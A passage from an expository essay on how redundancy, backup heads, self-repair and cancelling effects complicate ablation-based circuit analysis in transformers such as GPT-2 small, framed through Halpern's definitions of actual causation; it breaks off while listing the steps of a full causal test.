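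The reason for the pattern is less clear. The three connections form a path from the input to the output, and breaking a path in one place should do as much damage as breaking it in two places, so other routes must be involved. The researchers also replaced the missing signals with zeros, which may have put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

This experiment also doesn't show that the alternatives were active at the same time. Some other part of the network might have changed its behaviour only after the first removal, as backup heads do. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backups because they are already active in normal operation. But even if a circuit can do the task when everything else is set to zero, that doesn't show how much it contributed to the original answer.

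### What group removals can show

Removing a group can have a much larger effect than removing any one member simply because the members' individual effects add up. Researchers often infer redundancy from this difference, so their inference can be wrong.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well GPT-2 small copies sequences that appeared earlier in a text. Disabling the five known induction heads removed 60.8% of this ability. Disabling 30 heads, including those five, removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for similar random groups. Wang concludes that the other 25 heads, which have very little effect individually, contain redundant machinery. But those 25 heads could account for the whole difference without any redundancy if each contributed about 1.4 percentage points. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing the effect of disabling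 the group with the sum of the individual effects.

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating a single unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words similarly had a negligible effect on the model's predictions. The paper attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance", saying that the model spreads each feature over many units. It recommends removing the direction that represents the feature, which affects all the units together and could reveal a feature that single ablations miss. But a feature spread over many units isn't necessarily overdetermined, since a thousand units might each supply a thousandth of the effect. The paper's stronger evidence of redundancy is that ablating a whole block of units had a larger effect than the individual ablations would predict.

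*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of why language models express too much confidence in their answers, reports the opposite result. Ablating the ten most important components together had a much larger effect than ablating any one of them, but a much smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects. This suggests that the components are partly links in the same path, or that they need each other, as in an AND gate. If ablating either of two components breaks a path, adding their individual effects counts the same damage twice.

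### Is it acceptable to miss some causes?

Nobody can test every combination of components, so a search can miss some causes. Mueller argues that these omissions aren't random. Networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a search that misses redundant causes would then give a distorted picture of how the network works. He doesn't identify which kinds of information these are, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

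A positive but-for result holds even if the researcher missed other causes. An engineer who only wants a way to change the network's behaviour may not need to find the others. But redundancy makes negative results unreliable, and a researcher relies on those results when claiming that a component played no part or that a circuit is complete.

When a search misses causes, its results can also be hard to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and compared the circuits. For EdgePruning circuits with 5,000 connections on the IOI task, two runs differed in about 510 more connections when the researchers used noising alone than when they combined it with denoising. For ACDC, the difference was 127. Someone who ran the search only once would not know that another run would have selected different connections.

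Mueller recommends using more varied inputs, and activating inactive components as well as removing active ones. Other researchers score whole sets of components and use sampling to avoid testing every combination, as in *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026).

### Do graded effects solve the problem?

The rock examples have only two outcomes, whereas a network's scores can change by any amount, so a redundant component may still have a small effect. Mueller argues that such effects can be missed, especially when a component's output flattens out. Researchers also tend to set a minimum score for including a component in a circuit, which turns a graded result back into a yes-or-no one.

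The objection is partly right. Suppose the three components affect the logit difference directly, with no ceiling:

logit difference = 2A + 2B + 2C − 1

With all three components active, the difference is 5. Removing them one after another lowers it to 3, then 1, then −1. Each component has a graded score of 2 when removed alone, so a one-at-a-time search identifies all three. But the answer changes only when all three are gone, so none is a but-for cause, and each still has a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

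Even this success depends on the choice of measure. If the network has only two possible answers, logit differences of 5, 3, 1 and −1 correspond to probabilities of 99.3%, 95.3%, 73.1% and 26.9%. The first removal lowers the probability by 4 percentage points and the third lowers it by 46. A researcher who uses probabilities and ignores effects below 5 points would leave all three components out of the circuit, while one who uses logits would include them all.

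## Preemption and backup circuits

In the example with the ceiling, all three components were active during the run. A network may also contain a component that becomes active only when another one fails, and single ablations then mislead in a different way. Let P be a primary component that is active in the run we want to explain, and let B be its backup:

B = 1 − P
output = max(P, B)

This is preemption in its simplest form. P corresponds to Suzy's throw, and B to Billy's rock hitting an intact bottle.

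| Setting | P | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P ablated, B frozen at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating P alone leaves the output at 1 because B takes over. If the researcher ablates P and also holds B at 0, its value in the actual run, the output falls to 0. P is therefore an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, with B = 0 as the witness (the fact held fixed). B is neither a cause nor part of one, since changing it from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 1.

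Ablating P or B alone gives each a score of zero. A researcher who concludes that neither played a part is wrong about P, which produced the output. She is right about B, but if she ignores it she may wrongly predict that disabling P would stop the behaviour. Identifying P is enough to explain a past answer, but to prevent that answer in future she needs to know about both components.

### When single ablation finds the primary

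Mueller says that single ablation finds the primary cause in cases of preemption. In the example above it doesn't, because the backup restores the output completely. Suppose instead that

output = max(P, rB)

where r is the fraction that the backup restores. Ablating P now lowers the output from 1 to r, so P's score is 1 − r. With r = 0.7, the score is 0.3, and a graded measure detects P. But if the network answers "yes" whenever the output is above 0.5, the answer survives, so P still fails the but-for test. Mueller's claim therefore holds for graded scores if repair is incomplete, and for answers only if repair is too weak to preserve them. If r is above 1, ablating P raises the output, and P appears to have been harmful.

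The noising scores of Vaidyanathan and colleagues for the IOI circuit show how much this can matter. Only one of the three name movers, head 10.0, ranks among the top ten heads, and another, head 9.6, appears harmful.

### Backup name movers and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in 2022 by removing the three name movers and looking for other heads that then had a direct effect on the logit difference. They selected the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and were not in the other groups, a choice they called arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the wrong name, and one attends to the repeated name and writes negatively. The selection did not require a head's effect to have grown after the removal.

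One suspected cause of the backups in GPT-2 was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, although it could still have contributed in GPT-2.

The Chinchilla experiment used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, the researchers compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's output raises the logit of the predicted token while everything else keeps its original value. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt (ablation) and later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect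 was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation also changes the input to later layers.

Later layers were offsetting the loss. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues called this kind of compensation by a later attention layer the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrew its heads. Late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. These two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

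A small model illustrates self-repair. Its output is x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The function f is 0 while x has its normal value and becomes u if anything changes x. With u = 1, this gives the same results as the example of P and B. In a second model, f = −x, so the later component always cancels the earlier one. Ablating x doesn't change the output of either model, but only the first contains a backup.

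The study ends with the question of whether responsibility lies with the layer that had the effect in the intact network or with the circuits that compensate for its loss, and it suggests using Halpern's framework to answer it. If those circuits act only once the layer is lost, the framework clearly identifies the layer as the cause. But many of the compensating components were already active in the intact network. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the compensating response, and almost all of that response came from MLPs that had already been lowering the logit.

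### Imperfect repair of single heads

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads in several model families, using ordinary text like that on which the models had been trained. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

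For example, if a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the effect of ablation. An average repair rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a backup would have preserved a particular answer.

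Some of the repair involves no backup at all. Rushing and Nanda found it even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where nothing follows except the final rescaling. That step divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation, then

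change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

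Another part of the repair comes from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave this way. In Llama-7B, for one head they tested, a single neuron offset 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved vary with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

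Rushing and Nanda also describe a mechanism that would be genuine preemption. Several heads may be able to do the same task, such as copying a name. The earliest one does it and writes a signal that the task is done, so later heads stay inactive. If a researcher ablates the first head, the signal never appears and a later head does the task instead. As evidence, they report that backup name movers start copying names when they receive the input that the name movers normally receive. They regard the idea as speculative, and note that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have replacements.

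They argue that circuit searches can tolerate incomplete repair because a search only needs to separate important components from unimportant ones. Importance is so unevenly distributed that a head can lose much of its measured effect and still stand out. This is reasonable for ordinary text, but they acknowledge that on narrow tasks, repair can restore all of the lost effect or more. Heads 9.9 and 9.6 are examples of how this can affect the scores.

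### Searching for backups after removing the primaries

A backup that is inactive in the intact network can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component. In the example, B has an activation of 0, ablating it changes nothing, and changing it slightly doesn't affect the output either. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score based only on these three pieces of information can always tell a backup from an irrelevant component. They instead measure how much a component's effect grows when the primaries are removed.

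Let S be the set of primaries and u the component under test. The method compares two changes in the network's logits:

change with S present = logits(intact) − logits(u ablated)
change with S removed = logits(S ablated) − logits(S and u ablated)

The score is the size of the second change minus the size of the first. Size means the average squared change across the vocabulary, weighted so that tokens to which the intact network assigns high probability count most. In the example, ablating B changes nothing while P is present but removes the whole output once P is gone, so B has a positive score. An irrelevant component has a score of zero.

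Gong and colleagues tested the method on the IOI circuit. Removing all three name movers lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. They then ranked the other 141 heads and measured how well the ranking identified the eight documented backups. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so 0.5 is chance. Their method scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665.

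The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not merely to damage to the network. Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that most closely matched the name movers in depth and in the size of their effects. Removing these groups instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40.

A list with a high AUC can still have heads that aren't backups near the top. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-network method. AUC also depends only on order, so a backup whose effect grew slightly can rank above heads whose effects didn't grow at all.

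In a more practical test, adding the recovered heads to the circuit improved its predictions about interventions. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the response of a circuit with only the primary path differed from the full network's by 0.47 in logit difference. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at about 0.50. A circuit that omits the backup heads may therefore describe the intact network well and still mispredict what happens when part of it fails.

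The method requires the researcher to specify the primary components. Ablating one component at a time can also miss these, because backups can fully compensate for the loss. In the IOI task, Wang and colleagues had already identified the primaries by other means.

### Freezing the backups

Gong and colleagues also ran an experiment close to Halpern's test. They removed the name movers and held the documented backups at their outputs from the intact run. Freezing the backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, bringing the total drop to about 0.85, three times the drop when the backups could change.

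Freezing the backups blocks only their response to the removal, which is what someone asking about the original run needs. Ablating them would also remove their original contribution. The two operations have the same effect in the P and B example only because B's actual value was 0. In GPT-2 small, the eight backups directly contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before the removal (the match with the freezing result is a coincidence) and 1.68 after it.

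The experiment still doesn't show that the name movers caused an answer. The logit difference still averaged about 1.7 in favor of "Mary". To apply the test to one run, a researcher would have to check whether the answer itself changed and, since the test removes three heads at once, whether removing one or two would have been enough. If the answer didn't change, freezing a different set of components might still reveal that it depended on the name movers.

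Freezing the eight heads that Gong and colleagues' own method ranked highest caused a drop of 0.90, more than freezing the documented backups, so important compensating heads evidently lie outside the published group. They also tried choosing heads by the size of their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it. Freezing the heads chosen this way caused a drop of only 0.03, even though adding them to the primary circuit had reduced the prediction gap to 0.18, the best result of all. A set of heads can therefore reproduce the network's overall response without containing the heads that compensate for the removal.

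A direct-effect measurement resembles an extreme version of this experiment. As McGrath and colleagues define it, the researcher changes one component and holds every other component at its original value, which freezes every possible backup. If the answer changes, the component is an actual cause, with the rest of the network as the witness. Path patching works similarly, which is how Wang and colleagues could identify the name movers despite self-repair.

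But freezing everything also blocks the routes through which a component acted. An S-inhibition head works mainly by influencing the name movers, so it would have little effect if the researcher froze them. A large direct effect can therefore support a causal claim, but a small one can't rule it out. Freezing only the backups avoids this problem if the researcher already knows which components are backups.

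Like other patches, freezing can give later layers a combination of activations that no text would produce, and this may cause part of the measured loss.

### Does ablation switch on a reserve?

All of this assumes that a backup is inactive until the primary fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components were already responding to the primary before the ablation. On their account, ablation removes the signal these components were opposing, so they stop opposing it, and this looks like repair.

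A single ablation can't distinguish these accounts, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the primary's activation gradually. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true and a false version of the same statement. If the activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on its partner, they set it to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

At λ = 1 the activation has its actual value, at λ = −1 it has its partner's value, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between and favours neither. At each setting, they measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer and fitted a straight line:

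E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the primary's signal, and γ is the response to that signal. A component with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B shows how a counterweight can look like a backup. On true statements, its "own" value is −0.33 and γ is −0.73. In the intact network it contributes −0.33 − 0.73 = −1.06, which works against the right answer. At λ = 0 it contributes −0.33. A researcher comparing only these two states would record the 0.73 increase as compensation, although the neuron's response to the primary follows the same equation throughout.

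Ahmad and colleagues studied 81 such components in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three settings accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance at two intermediate settings, depending on the model. This suggests that the response is gradual, but it may not be linear, because joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the intermediate results better than the fitted lines did.

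Averaging weakens the evidence against a switch. Each point on the line is a mean over hundreds of prompt pairs. If a component switched on abruptly, but at a different setting for each prompt, the average could still change gradually. Ruling this out would require response curves for individual prompts.

A deeper difficulty with treating the two accounts as rivals is that the equation B = 1 − P also describes a standing response that exists before any ablation. If P can take intermediate values, B rises steadily as P falls, so B has a negative slope and counts as a counterweight by the definition above, even though it contributes nothing in the intact run. A negative slope alone is therefore compatible with both a reserve and active opposition. The two differ in the value of own + γ, the contribution at λ = 1, which is about zero for a reserve and negative for a component that was working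 against the answer.

Ahmad and colleagues also point out that, whichever account is right, standard ablations correspond to values of λ that the researcher doesn't choose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on one prompt and 2 on its partner. Setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −5, far beyond the partner's value. If the two activations are 3 and −3, setting it to zero corresponds to λ = 0. The same ablation can remove the signal on one prompt and strongly reverse it on another, which may explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed.

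### What the eight backup heads do

Three of these studies examined the same IOI heads, so their results can be compared more closely, though their methods differ in ways that affect the numbers.

| Study | Heads removed or changed | Replacement | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Zero | Direct contribution, or change across the whole vocabulary |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Output on a sentence with three other names | Total effect on the logit difference |
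| Ahmad and colleagues | 9.6, 9.9 | A graded mixture with the output on the same sentence with the names exchanged | Total effect on the logit difference, compared with the exchanged names |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised each backup twice, once in the intact network and once after noising the name movers. The cross-interaction is the second effect minus the first. The table shows both effects alongside the slopes from Ahmad and colleagues. The second effect is calculated by adding the cross-interaction to the first.

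| Head | Behaviour | Effect in intact network | Effect without name movers | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.13 | −0.004 (unclear) |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 | Not applicable |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | +0.18 | +0.27 | −0.012 (unclear) |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.31 | −0.084 |
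| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.11 | −0.018 |
| 11.2 | Favours the wrong name | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.127 |
| 9.7 | Writes negatively | +0.34 | +0.36 | Not applicable |

Three of the four heads that behave like name movers gain practically no effect when the name movers are removed. Heads 10.10 and 10.1 were already contributing and continue to do so, which makes them more like simultaneous causes than preempted ones. Head 9.0 could not have been a backup, because it is in the same layer as two of the name movers and an earlier layer than the third, so it cannot receive their output. The same is true of head 9.7.

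Head 10.2 is the closest to the textbook backup, with little effect in the intact network and about six times as much without the name movers. Head 11.2 fits the counterweight account because it opposes the right answer in the intact network and supports it once the name movers are removed. These two heads also have the steepest slopes among the backups in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment. The numerical values should differ because that experiment did not intervene on head 10.0 and used a different replacement, but it is reassuring that the same heads respond most.

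The eight effects in the table add up to 0.45 before the removal and 1.51 after it, which is roughly in line with the finding by Gong and colleagues that the backups' direct contribution about triples. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for around four-fifths of the increase, so a group can respond strongly even if most of its members don't. The sums are only a rough comparison, since individual effects need not add up to the effect of the group.

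Differences in measurement may explain the rest. A head's direct contribution can grow while its total effect stays the same, if later components offset the growth. A measure based on size can also mislead when an effect changes sign. Head 11.2's effect on the logit difference goes from −0.36 to +0.24, an improvement of 0.60, but its size falls from 0.36 to 0.24.

The largest response comes from head 10.7, a negative name mover outside the eight backups. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.886 for this head, seven times the next largest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its effect changes from −1.25 to +0.27 when the name movers are removed, a bigger change than that of all eight backups together. Much of the apparent repair in this circuit is therefore reduced opposition to the answer, as Ahmad and colleagues claim. Their explanation doesn't cover head 10.2, which had almost no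 effect on the answer to begin with.

With the freezing test, a researcher can establish that the name mover was a cause under either account of how the repair works. If she removes the name mover and holds a counterweight at its original, negative value, the resulting drop shows the name mover's full contribution, just as it does when she holds a reserve at zero. The dispute matters for the compensating head, which influenced the original answer if it was a counterweight but not if it was in reserve.

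### Compensation in other tasks

Compensation also occurs outside the IOI task. GPT-2 small can complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating one early MLP lowered the preference for later years by 0.37 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.52, but ablating both lowered it by 1.11, so each MLP matters more when the other is missing. This doesn't show whether either was a backup that was inactive until the other was ablated, because two active components whose combined effect is capped would give the same pattern. Ablating one while freezing the other would help to distinguish the two cases.

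Gong and colleagues looked for compensation more widely by removing various sets of primary heads and then freezing one head at a time. In 11 of 12 cases, heads whose effects had grown more also tended to do more of the repair. But the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so outside the circuit where the backups are already known, growth in a head's effect is a poor guide to how much of the repair it does.

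Some behaviours may have no substantial backup. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" can continue with a thing. Ablating just 20 connections almost eliminated the models' ability to separate the two kinds of sentence. The researchers then removed either these connections or the whole circuit, repeated the search on what remained, and found no strong backup circuit in either case.

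This is useful evidence against assuming that every behaviour has a backup, but the search could have missed one. It estimated the importance of each connection from gradients, which can overlook a backup whose connections matter only in combination. Also, one of the most important connections ran from the input to the first MLP. Removing it may have cut off information that any backup would have needed, so a backup could have been present but unable to function.

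## Causal chains that break and effects that cancel

A component can fail to affect an answer even when it has no backup, because its own effects may cancel. Component A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. Circuit diagrams make this easy to overlook. In the IOI circuit, previous-token heads feed induction heads, which feed S-inhibition heads, which feed the name movers, but this chain doesn't guarantee that a head at its start affects the answer.

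### The hiker and the boulder

Mueller explains the problem with an example from Ned Hall. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. Yet the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, because without it the hiker would have been in no danger.

Write R = 1 if the boulder rolls, D = 1 if the hiker ducks and L = 1 if the hiker lives:

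D = R
L = max(1 − R, D)

| Setting | R | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The hiker doesn't duck | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No boulder | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No boulder; D held at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ducking is a but-for cause of the hiker's survival, and the boulder is a but-for cause of ducking. But removing the boulder leaves the hiker alive whether or not ducking is held fixed, so in this model the boulder is not an actual cause of survival under the 2015 definition. Under Lewis's theory it is a cause, because a chain of dependence connects the boulder to survival. According to *Causes and Explanations*, Hall's own view was that causation by production is transitive but causation by dependence, which is the kind patching measures, is not.

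Graded effects can cancel in the same way. Suppose component A lowers the logit difference by 2 through its own term in the residual stream, but also activates component B, which raises it by 2. Ablating B lowers the logit difference by 2. Ablating A also switches B off, so both effects disappear and the logit difference stays the same.

Path patching would give a different result. If the researcher lets the ablation of A reach only B, the logit difference falls by 2. In the hiker's story, the equivalent is to add a variable for the boulder arriving where the hiker stands and hold it at 1 while removing the boulder from the slope. The hiker then doesn't duck and dies, so the 2015 definition counts the boulder as a cause of survival. This larger model has the same structure as preemption, with the absence of danger in the role of Billy's rock, so the equations alone can't distinguish a backup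 from a threat that disappears along with the boulder. In a network, the researcher can check whether the route held fixed contributed nothing in the original run, as a backup would, or worked against the answer, as a cancelling route would.

### When a chain holds

Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* describes another way for a chain to break. A dog bites Jim's right hand, so he presses a detonator with his left hand instead, and the bomb explodes. The bite changed which hand pressed the detonator, and the explosion depended on someone pressing it, but the bite made no difference to the explosion. Similarly, an early component in a network can shift a later head between two activations that both lead to "Mary". Setting that head to zero might change the answer, but nothing the early component does would change it.

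Halpern proves that if A is a but-for cause of B, and B is a but-for cause of C, then A is a but-for cause of C whenever two further conditions hold:

- For every value B can take, some value of A would produce it.
- B lies on every causal path from A to C.

The dog bite fails the first condition, because Jim would have pressed the button with or without the bite. The boulder fails the second, because it makes the hiker duck but also threatens the hiker directly.

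Mueller argues that neural networks will rarely meet either condition. Many components influence each neuron or head, so a single earlier component probably can't drive it to every possible value. Parallel paths are an even greater obstacle. The output of a head in the first layer of GPT-2 small can pass through or skip each of 12 MLPs. In each of the 11 later layers, it can also pass through one of 12 heads or none. Even without counting movement between token positions, that gives 2^12 × 13^11, or about 7 × 10^15, paths to the final vector. Only one in 13 passes through any particular later head. Everything passes through the whole residual stream, so it would be a bottleneck, but it is too large a unit to explain much.

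Mueller concludes that dependence will generally not be transitive in networks. Halpern's proof supports a weaker conclusion, because the two conditions are sufficient for transitivity but not necessary. Effects along parallel paths don't have to cancel, and a chain may hold even if B lies on only some of the paths. Halpern also gives a necessary and sufficient condition, but checking it saves no work, because it requires finding a value of A that would have changed C. So a researcher can't infer A's effect on the answer from the links between them, but she can measure it by patching A and recomputing everything after it.

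### How a number feature arises in Pythia-70M

If researchers keep only the components that change the output, they may not learn how the network produced those components' activations. Mueller illustrates this with a circuit that Marks and colleagues published in 2024 for how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists, for instance by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The circuit consists of features, which are directions in activation space that a sparse autoencoder extracts so that people can interpret them.

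Marks and colleagues found one mechanism in the circuit that copies earlier parts of the list and another that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism started at an attention feature in layer 3 that had no incoming connections, so the circuit didn't show how the network had recognised a sequence.

Mueller reran the method with the activation of this feature as the target instead of the logit difference. In the new circuit, first-layer features that detect particular numbers led to features for sequences of numbers in any order, and then to features for increasing sequences. A parallel route started with features for all commas and narrowed to commas in lists of numbers. The results also suggested that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to numerical sequences, although it had looked like a general succession feature in the original circuit.

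This is a single case, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. It also explains why the feature activates, not why the model answers "4". The number detectors affect the feature and the feature affects the answer, but the number detectors still may not affect the answer.

Researchers therefore can't explain how the network built its decision from simpler parts if they require every component to affect the output, but they include many components of little relevance if they keep every local link. Mueller's new circuit, for example, included features for citations with a number in square brackets, probably because the text sample had many such citations.

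Mueller suggests choosing according to purpose. Knowing which components change the output may be enough to edit or prune the network, but predicting how it will handle new inputs requires at least some local links. More varied inputs would help exclude incidental features like the one for citations. Mueller also recommends treating each connection in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it joins. A circuit read this way can explain how a decision was composed, but it doesn't establish that the components at the start made a difference to it.

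### A head that lowers the right answer

Cancellation also occurs between components that push the output in opposite directions. In the IOI circuit, the negative name movers lower the score of "Mary", the answer the network gives. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general job:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text. For example, they may continue "All's fair in love and" with "love".
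2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. It lowers the word's logit, which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared. Head 10.7 therefore suppresses it, but not strongly enough to change the network's top prediction.

To test this account, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the network's predictions, measured by KL divergence, but only 45% measured by the absolute change in loss (the prediction error that training minimises). The head reduces loss on average, although it worsens almost as many predictions as it improves. It also reduces overconfidence. Without its direct contribution, GPT-2 small goes from overconfident overall to underconfident.

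Because of copy suppression, the name movers have two opposing effects on the logit for "Mary". They raise it directly, but this also causes head 10.7 to lower it. The boulder similarly both threatened the hiker and made the hiker duck, but here the two effects cancel only partially. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

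Suppressing the wrong name can also support the right answer. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied Pythia models at different stages of training. Early on, the 160-million-parameter model usually preferred the repeated name, "John", and ranked the right name higher on only 31.7% of prompts. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that would later suppress it had barely developed. The activations at the second "John" worked against the right answer at this stage but supported it by the end of training. Replacing them with random values raised the logit difference by 0.92 at the early stage and lowered it by 4.13 at the end.

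### Opposition depends on the other heads

If head 10.7 suppresses whatever the network is about to copy, it should do less harm when other heads support "Mary" less. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern when they noised the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers towards "Mary". Noising S-inhibition head 8.6 shrank the noising score of head 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62, and that of the other negative name mover, head 11.10, from −0.83 to −0.41. All eight pairings of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover showed the same kind of dependence.

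Individual scores are therefore poor predictors of the effect of noising a supporter and an opponent together. The measured interaction between head 8.6 (score +1.21) and head 10.7 (score −1.25) implies that noising both would lower the logit difference by about 0.6, whereas adding their scores predicts almost no change. Head 10.7 lowers the logit difference partly in response to support that head 8.6 helps create, so that part of head 10.7's effect disappears when head 8.6 is noised.

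The same problem affects whole groups, which is why noising all 144 heads does less damage than noising only the 26 circuit heads (3.68 against 4.75). Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising only the circuit did more damage on 860 of 1,000 sentence pairs, so a few extreme cases don't explain the difference. The original lead averages about 3.5, so noising every head leaves the two names roughly level. Noising only the circuit leaves "John" ahead by about 1, because the other 118 heads together then push the output towards "John". Calling a component a supporter or an opponent is therefore incomplete without specifying the state of the rest of the network.

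### Is an opponent one of the causes?

There is a good case for leaving head 10.7 out of an account of what caused the answer "Mary". Removing it usually makes "Mary" win by more, so it fails the but-for test. It still fails when other components are held fixed, because its contribution counts against "Mary". Under the 2015 definition, people who vote for a losing candidate are likewise not causes of the winner's victory.

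One reason to include the head is that an account of a decision often has to explain more than which answer ranked first. Noising head 10.7 would raise the average lead from about 3.5 to about 4.75. On a prompt with those values, the probability of "Mary" in a choice between the two names would rise from 97% to 99%. The head is therefore a but-for cause of the probability on that prompt being no higher than 97%. Leaving the head out would also lead to wrong predictions about interventions, because its effect becomes positive once the name movers are removed.

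Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, accept both aims and provide a measure for each. They start from a circuit's faithfulness:

f = (LD of the circuit − LD with everything ablated) / (LD of the full network − LD with everything ablated)

Suppose the full network has a logit difference of 3.5, ablating everything reduces it to 0, and a circuit without the negative heads reaches 4.9. Then f is 4.9/3.5, or 1.4. CPR averages f over circuits of different sizes, so leaving out the negative heads raises the score. CMD averages the distance between f and 1, so the extra 0.4 counts as an error. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that promote a behaviour and CMD for explaining the full algorithm.

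*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying opponents. If a method ranks components by the size of their effect, a strong opponent may enter a small circuit before the supporters that outweigh it. The circuit then performs badly and gets a poor CMD score. This is a fair criticism of CMD, but it doesn't make the opponent irrelevant to the algorithm.

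The disagreement about causes is largely about which outcome is being explained. Head 10.7 affected the margin by which "Mary" won but did not cause the network to choose "Mary". In "All's fair in love and", the same operation, copy suppression, would be a but-for cause of the answer if "love" ranked first without the head and "war" ranked first with it.

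## Testing for actual causes in a real network

Each experiment described so far carries out only part of the test in Halpern's 2015 definition. Gong and colleagues froze the backup heads but averaged the results over many sentences. Yavuz tested every subset of 12 neurons on individual questions without holding any other components fixed. Applying the full test to one answer requires a search that combines these steps.

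### The full procedure

To find the actual causes of a single answer, a researcher would need to do the following:

1. Run the network on one input and save every activation.
2. Define the outcome as something that either happened or didn't, such as "Mary" scoring above "John", or an AI agent choosing to delete a file.
3. List the components that will count as variables.
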